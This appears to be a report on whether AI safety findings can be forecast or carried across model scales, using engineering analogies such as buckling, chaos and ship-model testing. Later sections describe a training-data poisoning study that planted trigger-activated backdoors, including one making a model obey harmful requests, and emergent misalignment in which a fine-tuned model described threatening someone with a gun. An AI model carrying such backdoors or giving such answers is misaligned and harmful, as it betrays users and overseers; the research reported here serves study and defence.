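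Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The label stays the most common one as long as this probability is above one half, which gives a safe radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Changing each of the 150,528 values in the earlier example by 0.002 would move the image by about 0.78, well inside the radius. Changing each by 0.003 would move it slightly outside. The guarantee covers changes in every direction, and testers don't need to know what happens inside the network. Continuity in steel lets engineers make the same kind of inference from tested to untested cases. But the guarantee applies only to the combined vote, not to the original network, and because testers have to estimate p by sampling, there is a small, known chance that the stated radius is too large.

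Islam and colleagues similarly used averaging to remove the effects of rounding. From a single run, they estimated the steepest slope for their prompt at over 900. When they averaged 100 slightly noisy runs, the estimate settled near 600, close to the true value of 615.

The method helps much less with text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Jones studied, each embedding has 896 numbers, and no two tokens' embeddings are more than 1.21 apart. Noise with σ = 0.5 would move each embedding by about 15, which would erase the original words. Much weaker noise would preserve the text, but the radius would shrink in proportion and might not reach any other token. In that case, the guarantee would cover only the text that the testers had already tried.

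Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of what people care about. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a harmless paraphrase may change nearly every token. Testers could instead delete or replace words at random and aim for a guarantee that covers a certain number of changed words, but that number is a poor measure for the same reason. Smoothing also needs a vote between a few fixed labels, so it could work for a filter that marks requests as "safe" or "unsafe", but not for a model that writes essays, because 1,000 essays have no most common label.

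### Buckling and chaos

Physical systems also jump, and engineers build with them anyway. If someone stands a steel ruler on its end and presses down, it stays straight at first and then bows out to one side. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens for a column whose ends can turn freely:

P = π²EI/L².

Here E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length. A ruler 300 mm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick buckles at about 46 newtons, the weight of 4.7 kg. With just 1 percent more load, the middle moves sideways by about 27 mm. A ruler twice as long buckles at a quarter of the load. Engineers can't rely on small changes in load having small effects near this threshold, but they can calculate where it is and keep the load well below it.

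In a chaotic system, small differences grow until prediction fails. The weather is the best-known example. Two nearly identical states separate roughly as

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ exp(λt),

where δ is the difference between them and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose that λ is 0.3 per step and the starting difference is a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶. The difference reaches 1 percent after about 107 steps. Making the starting point a million times more accurate buys only 46 more steps. Forecasters can't remove this limit, but they can estimate how far ahead a forecast is worth making.

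Ordinary text generation doesn't fit this exponential formula well. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly disturbed the embeddings of prompts for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran it at temperature zero. Inside the network, the disturbance behaved smoothly and stayed almost exactly proportional to its original size. In about 90 percent of pairs of outputs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference inside the network could even shrink. Then one token changed and the texts separated quickly, with no gradual warning in the text itself. Jaca and colleagues consider the model chaotic, but exponential curves fitted its behaviour poorly.

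Jones obtained much better predictions by removing the jump that comes from selecting a single token. The program instead fed back the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed and the text did not accumulate, so this system differs from an ordinary chatbot. Jones ran Qwen2.5-0.5B at 262,144 combinations of temperature and "steering" (adding a fixed list of numbers inside the network). About 30 percent of the combinations were chaotic, and most of the others settled into a repeating loop of words.

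A chart like this can help predict whether a small numerical change will alter the text. When Jones changed only how the computer batched its calculations, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic cases and in 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs diverged close to the step predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. Jones also used the network's slopes to forecast how long the system would stay near certain thresholds, and 42 of 48 forecasts were right to within one cycle. A worst-case bound on the slopes was far less useful, because it ruled out chaos only at temperatures above roughly 2,700, while the highest temperature at which Jones found chaos without steering was about 1.9.

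But the chart changes with the prompt. Jones repeated the measurements on a wider range of settings with 19 prompts, some only slight variations on the original. Every prompt produced some chaos, but at different settings. About 48 percent of the settings were chaotic for at least one prompt, and only 3 percent were chaotic for at least half. An engineer can use Euler's formula to calculate the buckling load of a new column from its dimensions and the stiffness of its material. Nobody has a comparable formula for a new prompt, so Jones had to run the model again to find the chaotic settings.

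## Do abilities grow steadily with scale or appear abruptly?

As developers train larger language models on more text, the models' average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, which developers can extend to predict the error of models they haven't trained yet. Some individual abilities also improve steadily, but others stay at the level of guessing and then improve quickly, and a few get worse. This makes it harder to argue that the next model will be safe, because the danger usually comes from a specific ability, such as breaking into a computer, rather than from the model's average error.

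### The scaling law for loss

The loss is the average of the penalty that the training program gives for each next-token prediction. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

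L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It isn't zero, because several different words could reasonably follow "The tank is", and even a perfect predictor could only give each its correct odds. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

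*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports the fitted values E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With these values, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the text shrinks the third by 18 percent. Each doubling therefore reduces its term by a smaller amount than the one before.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their results that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for about the same amount of computation. Gopher was an existing model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for the smaller model. They trained the smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The prediction held even though Chinchilla was more than four times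 larger than any model they had used to fit the formula.

The scaling law is a predictive regularity, though a weaker one than σ = pr/t. Engineers derive the tank formula from a balance of forces, while the constants in the scaling law come only from fitting a curve to data. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, they estimated B at 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of about 1,300. Changes in β can partly offset changes in B, so this uncertainty matters less than its size suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the parameters.

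The bigger limitation is that the formula predicts only the average loss. A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.0 to 14.6 percent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher, and nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula.

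### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. In the LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion.

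Such a pattern can mislead people. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. But PaLM, a later model without that design change, beat chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters.

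Some of these jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole task is p⁵⁰. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.99, the chance of success rises from about 0.5 percent to 8 percent and then to 61 percent. The average number of wrong steps falls gradually, from 5 to 2.5 and then to 0.5.

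A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If testers give the weakest of these three models 100 tasks, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing them all, and they might then conclude that it lacks the ability. With 2,000 tasks, they would expect about ten successes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of effect explains many claims of emergence. In BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 language tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead, the jump became a steady rise. When they kept the original measure but generated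 more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced apparent jumps by changing how they scored networks. Small networks got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters as they grew, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. The researchers did not claim that real emergence is impossible. Wei and colleagues had already noted that measures without partial credit can hide gradual gains.

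### Which measure matters for safety

Many of the outcomes that a safety case has to rule out are all-or-nothing. A researcher can usefully measure the average number of wrong steps per attempt, but an attacker either breaks into a network or doesn't. An analyst therefore can't dismiss a jump in ability just because a more gradual measure would have smoothed it out. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people care about. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes unpredictable abilities as a problem for deployment and governance, especially if they include deception.

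In principle, an analyst could forecast the smooth measure, per-step accuracy p, and calculate the all-or-nothing measure, p⁵⁰, from it. But when p is close to 1, a small error in p produces a large error in p⁵⁰. The slope of p⁵⁰ is 50p⁴⁹, which is about 0.3 when p is 0.90 and about 31 when p is 0.99. An analyst who forecasts 0.98 for a model that reaches 0.99 is off by only one percentage point per step, but would predict a success rate of 36 percent when the true rate is 61 percent.

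The steps of a real task aren't independent, because a model that checks its work may recover from a mistake, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Attackers may also be able to try many times. If each attempt succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who can easily recognise a success may therefore have a usable tool well before the score for single attempts rises sharply.

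Smooth measures can also mislead, because they can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Suppose a test has four options per question and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, which is much better, even though neither model has learned to match questions to answers.

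Du and colleagues also found jumps that remained when they used continuous measures. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they conclude that emergent abilities appear when the loss reaches a "tipping point". They therefore prefer to define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have, whatever their size.

Some thresholds have a clear mechanical cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a transformer can't solve at all unless it has enough layers, and harder versions need more layers. So the choice of metric explains many of the jumps that people reported in 2022, but not all of them.

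### Why scores on single tasks resist forecasts

Performance on a task can be hard to forecast even if the score never jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the reason using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. They examined each step in calculating a score to see where the connection with training computation weakened.

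The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this number correlated strongly with the amount of computation (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. After the next steps, which compare the correct answer with the wrong answers on offer, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

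Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if a single wrong answer has 0.6. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong answers offered, by amounts that vary by orders of magnitude. These shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. Forecasting a score would therefore require forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, and nobody yet knows whether that can be done accurately.

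Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed results on 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

The trend for a task could also depend on how the experiment was set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another task, the apparent ranking of two collections of training text reversed when researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. Lourie and colleagues used data from existing projects and say better methods may overcome these problems.

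Some of the irregularity seems controllable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to ability across changes in size, architecture and even the method of dividing text into tokens, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. This would help an analyst more if the developer trained a whole series of models on one data set than if it changed the data for each new model. Fine-tuning is another complication. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that it can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training computation.

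Forecasters have also tried replacing simple formulas with neural networks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict how a model's accuracy would develop from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve, and the method also worked on families of models that it had not trained on. This is encouraging, but the predictor was tested on models that already existed, which is a somewhat weaker test than publishing a forecast before a model is trained. An average error of 2 percent could also hide a large error on an important task. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tested earlier methods of this general kind on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which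 are closer to the abilities that worry safety analysts.

### Luck in training

All of these forecasts assume that a model's size and training data determine its ability. But the starting parameters and the order of the training text are random. Programmers control both with a number called a seed, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, they split into a group that added the longer numbers well and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group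 became the larger one.

Some models much smaller than the size at which that jump occurs already had the ability. A researcher who trained one model of each size could easily miss this and conclude from the jump that the ability needs a larger model. The experiments did show a minimum size, since one-layer models never succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a continuous measure based on loss and still found the two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't produce them.

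The same thing happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which depends on the sentence's grammar, and an incorrect rule that depends only on word order. On new sentences where the two rules produce different questions, most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored zero.

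Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large models from scratch 80 times, so they took existing Qwen models, replaced part of the last layers with random numbers and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10 percent exam questions in the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which scored close to zero on MMLU because it failed to answer in the required format. The training losses of the two groups, however, formed a single smooth cluster. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around the level of guessing or better. This suggests that luck matters less once a model is well above the threshold for a task. But frontier models always have some tasks near the threshold, and as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers can usually train a very large model only once. They therefore can't see how other runs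 would have turned out.

Abilities can also appear suddenly during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using copies saved throughout ten training runs of each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at a different time in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, copies were saved 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps.

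Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to changes in attention. When the ability appeared, some parts of the network began to attend to the previous token and others to the token they should copy. Researchers call a working combination of these parts an induction head. When the team inserted the new attention patterns into a copy of the network saved just before the leap, most of the ability appeared. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready before the leap, but testing only its output would have given almost no warning.

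A network can start getting new examples right long after it has learned its training examples. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables. The networks got every training example right but still failed on new ones, and they began to get the new ones right only after much more training. Researchers now use "grokking" for any such late improvement.

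A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it gains abilities suddenly. If a model acquires thousands of small skills at different times, each one lowers the average loss only slightly, and the separate drops add up to a smooth curve. But when Baherwani and colleagues trained a simple network on an artificial task with only 16 outputs to learn, the loss fell in visible steps.

### What a safety analyst can extrapolate

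Recent frontier models show the same contrast between a steadily rising average and an abrupt rise on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the rise in the best score since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and a September 2026 update gave 14 points a year since September 2024. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, reached 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. At its usual rate, the index would have risen about seven points over those six months.

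Analysts often have to work with records like these, which are not scaling curves because the models came from different companies and differed in much more than size. Even the steady record has to be extrapolated with care. Epoch AI found that the index had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. An analyst who had extended that earlier rate to September 2026 would have forecast a score about 17 points too low, which is the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra.

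The ARC-AGI-3 result also depended on the ordinary program around the model, often called a harness. With the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent using the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent using one that included OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs. A forecast based only on parameters, data and loss would miss that difference, and users can improve a harness after the safety case is finished.

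An analyst can therefore predict the loss of a model a few times larger than those used in the fit fairly confidently, if the design and data stay the same. It is also reasonable to forecast a broad index of abilities a year ahead, with a wide margin in case the trend changes. For a single dangerous ability, the most useful forecast is probably a range of probabilities, based on several training runs of smaller models and enough test questions to detect success rates well below 1 percent. If all the smaller models fail, that is weak evidence that the next, larger one will fail too.

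Columns also have a threshold, but engineers can calculate the buckling load with Euler's formula and keep the actual load at a third of it. Nobody has a formula for the model size at which a given ability will appear, so developers can't choose a size safely below the threshold. They have to test each new model for the ability, including the copies saved during training.

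## Can experiments on small models stand in for large ones?

Small models can stand in for large ones on some questions, such as which learning rate to use and, most of the time, which text to train on. They are much less reliable for predicting whether the large model will be safe. Developers use small models anyway because they can't afford to test every idea at full size. Shipbuilders have a similar problem, and since the nineteenth century they have towed scale models through tanks of water to deal with it.

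### A ship at one-tenth scale

Similitude is the set of conditions under which a small model behaves like the full-size system, so that engineers can scale up measurements from the model. Matching the shape isn't enough, because a correctly shaped model ship still makes the wrong pattern of waves if it moves at the wrong speed.

To find the conditions, engineers first list every quantity that matters. The drag force R on a hull depends on its speed v and length L, on the water's density ρ and viscosity μ (its resistance to flowing), and on gravity g, which pulls the waves back down. These six quantities involve three independent dimensions, namely mass, length and time. The Buckingham pi theorem lets an engineer rewrite any physical equation between n quantities in k independent dimensions as an equation between n − k dimensionless groups, which are combinations whose units cancel. Here 6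 − 3 leaves three groups, and one way to choose them gives

R/(ρv²L²) = f(v/√(gL), ρvL/μ).

The group on the left is a drag coefficient. The first group inside the brackets is the Froude number, which governs the waves, and the second is the Reynolds number, which governs friction. If both numbers are the same for the model and the ship, the drag coefficients are too, so an engineer can calculate the ship's drag from a measurement on the model without knowing the function f.

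A scale model in water can't match both the Froude number and the Reynolds number of the full-size ship. At one-tenth scale, the model would have to move √10, or about 3.16, times slower than the ship to match the Froude number, but ten times faster to match the Reynolds number. For a ship that sails at 10 metres per second, those speeds are 3.16 and 100 metres per second. A liquid with a lower ratio of viscosity to density could allow both to match, but the ratio would have to be about one thirty-second of water's, and even mercury's is about a ninth.

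Naval engineers therefore match the Froude number and correct for the friction. Suppose that the ship is 100 m long. Its Reynolds number is about 1 billion, and the model's is about 32 million. Engineers usually define the drag coefficient with half the hull's wetted area in place of L², and a standard formula for the friction part is

0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)²,

where Re is the Reynolds number. This gives 0.00248 for the model and 0.00153 for the ship. If the model's total coefficient in the tank is 0.00400, then 0.00152 is left after subtracting its friction. Most of this remainder comes from waves, so it should be the same for the ship. Adding the ship's own friction gives 0.00305. An engineer who skipped the correction would overestimate the drag by 31 percent.

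The correction works because engineers know which part of the model's drag doesn't scale correctly to the ship and can calculate that part separately. The split between waves and friction is only approximate, so they also compare their predictions with trials of finished ships. But they can't use the theorem to check whether their list of quantities is complete. For instance, the list leaves out surface tension, which distorts the waves if the model is very small.

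### What would have to match between two networks

The theorem is almost no help with neural networks, because their main quantities are counts, such as parameters, tokens and layers, which have no units to cancel. *AI Buckingham* (2026) explains that the number of dimensionless groups is the number of quantities minus the rank of a matrix that lists their dimensions, and that a quantity without units adds only a column of zeros. If all the columns are zeros, the rank is zero, so ten quantities still make ten groups. Researchers have to find out by experiment which combinations matter.

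The number of training tokens per parameter is one ratio that clearly must match between a small model and the large one it stands in for. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Gopher had about one token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20, so Chinchilla was not a scale model of Gopher.

The closest thing to similitude in networks so far concerns the loss curve, which shows how the loss falls during training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the curves of different-sized networks coincide almost exactly after a simple rescaling. The first tests used small networks on simple tasks. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, then found the same pattern in language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters,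 whose training computation varied a thousandfold. They divided each model's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed.

The curves matched only if the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same schedule for changing the learning rate, and the same value of

τ = B/(ηλD).

In this formula, B is the number of tokens in each training step, D is the total number of training tokens, η is the learning rate (roughly, how far each step moves the parameters), and λ controls weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Like the Froude number, τ has no units. It is roughly the fraction of the training run over which the algorithm averages its updates. If the average covers 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, τ is 0.1.

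The Llama-2 models, which Meta trained with differing values of τ and of tokens per parameter, have loss curves that don't match even after each is divided by its final loss. When models do share a curve, developers can use it to spot faults. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, a numerical error made its curve depart from the shared one well before the loss itself visibly rose. But dividing by the final loss removes the difference in how good the models are, so two models can follow the same curve even if only the larger one can write a working computer virus.

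### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high and slow if it is too low. The best rate normally depends on the network's width, which is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Tensor Programs V*, 2022) found that the best rate for a simple image network shifted roughly tenfold as they widened it from 256 to 8,192.

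They explain the cause with a very small example. Take a network that multiplies its input x by each of n numbers U₁ to Uₙ, multiplies the results by V₁ to Vₙ, and adds them up. Its output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the products VᵢUᵢ. Under the usual rules, each U starts at a random value of size around 1 and each V at around 1/√n. With a learning rate of 1, one training step adds θ times each list to the other, where θ depends on the error. The output becomes

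(V·U + θU·U + θV·V + θ²U·V)x.

The trouble comes from U·U, which is about n because it is a sum of n squares that are each about 1. If θ is 0.01, θU·U is about 1 at a width of 100 and about 100 at a width of 10,000, so the same training step changes the wider network's output a hundred times as much.

Maximal update parametrisation is a set of rules that removes this dependence on width. In the example, the rules start the V values at around 1/n, divide their learning rate by n, and multiply the learning rate for U by n. The two troublesome terms become θU·U/n and θnV·V, which are both about θ at any width. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network wouldn't work, because the word embeddings don't grow with width in this way and would hardly learn.

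Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 168 times as many. The tuning took 7 percent of the computation needed to train the large model. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as one twice as large, but it also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. In better-controlled tests on translation, settings copied from a small model using the new rules worked about as well as settings tuned directly on the larger model. When the settings were copied without the rules, training failed.

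The original rules had limits. They didn't cover settings that control overfitting, and some settings transferred poorly between networks of different depth (number of layers). Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended the rules to depth with a method they call CompleteP. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total, so a deeper network adds up more results. CompleteP divides each block's contribution by the number of layers L:

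h_new = h_old + F(h_old)/L,

where h is the running total and F is what the block computes. Some researchers had divided by √L instead, and had argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth with any such rule. Dey and colleagues found that dividing by L kept the best learning rate stable from 2 layers to 128, while dividing by √L did not.

Experiments with CompleteP also showed that good networks can be much deeper for their width than an influential earlier study had suggested. That study put the best ratio of width to depth at about 100. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, that means about 23 layers with a width of 2,300. With CompleteP, a ratio of only 10 came close to the best loss, which means about 108 layers with a width of 1,080 for the same number of parameters. Deeper networks had looked worse partly because they were trained with the wrong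 settings. Someone who compares a small and a large model without these rules can easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for an effect of size.

Researchers still disagree about why the transfer works. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), it depends heavily on a version of weight decay whose strength doesn't change with the learning rate, and the standard version gives poor transfer in long runs. The method mostly works, but developers have no agreed account of when it will fail, whereas naval engineers know which force their scale models don't match.

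Yang and colleagues point out that their result is odd, because the small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing with width, but if its behaviour had stopped changing too, nobody would need to train the large one. They suggest that the best learning rate is a "coarse" property that converges quickly as networks get wider, while what a network computes is a fine detail that converges much more slowly. They don't explain why the two converge at different rates. This is fairly discouraging for a safety analyst, since a dangerous ability seems more likely to be a fine detail than a coarse property.

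### Choosing training data with small runs

Developers also train small models to choose between collections of training text. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training 1,050 models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training a model of the smaller size takes about 2 percent of the computation needed for the larger.

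Reliability varied greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models were informative with 100,000 times less computation than the full runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of a partly trained full-size model did better than chance. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes did no better than ranking the collections at one size. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead of the share of correct answers often helped. With this kind of measure, 0.01 percent of the computation was enough to get more than 80 percent of the choices right on several tests, including MMLU and two sets of programming problems.

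Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the ranking of datasets can depend on the learning rate. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of one collection, one with more of its duplicate text removed. The original version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

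A simple approximation shows how the ranking of two collections of training text can depend on the size of the training step. A step of size η reduces the loss by about aη − bη², where a measures how well the text points the model in the right direction and b measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose a is 3 and b is 20 for one collection, and a is 2 and b is 5 for the other. At η = 0.01, the first collection reduces the loss by 0.028 and the second by 0.0195. At η = 0.1, the first reduces it by 0.10 and the second by 0.15, so the ranking reverses.

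Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, at least 30 times lower than usual, where the overshoot hardly matters. Across 23 collections, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings were tuned separately for each collection. They proved that the method works for a simplified type of network, but not for transformers. The small models are badly trained, much as a model ship has the wrong friction, but the developer needs them only to rank the collections.

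A ranking found on small models can hold for larger ones even when none of the underlying numbers do. A ranking is enough for choosing training data, but a safety case usually needs a number, such as how often a model will help someone make a weapon. Even the rankings have been checked only up to 1 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model.

### Counting poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by adding documents to its training text. The model then behaves normally until someone enters a trigger phrase. Researchers testing how the danger grows with scale have to decide what to hold fixed, and earlier studies chose the attacker's share of the text, for example 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of the length discussed below, which makes the attack look impractical for large models.

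Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

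The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. An analyst who had tested only the smallest model and assumed that success depended on this share would have predicted that an attacker needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest. The attacker actually needed at most 250, so the prediction would have been more than 20 times too high and would have made the largest model seem harder to poison than it was.

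The team tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the exact number needed could still change somewhat with model size. But it stayed between 100 and 250 while the clean text grew more than twentyfold, which is good evidence that the attack doesn't need a constant share of the training data. The result also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

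The experiments do not show whether such a backdoor would survive later fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging particular tasks, might also take more poisoned documents. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of a safety finding that carries over between model sizes, provided that poisoning is measured by the number of documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

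### Dangers that small models don't show

A small model sometimes shows no sign of a problem that appears in a large one. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave models the beginnings of sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A large model fine-tuned on secure code continued with "end the friendship", but when the same model was fine-tuned on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

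Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. A developer who had tested only models below 30 billion parameters would have found no misalignment. Dickson and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, had earlier tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found that larger models tended to be less misaligned, but this could have been chance, and extending the trend to still larger models would have led to the wrong prediction.

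Stopping fine-tuning early carried over between models better than the misalignment it was meant to prevent. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment occurred, this copy had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 percent. But the safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36 of about 40, and for one model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the seed changed. A developer can therefore reuse the method on another model, but has to find the stopping point again for each run.

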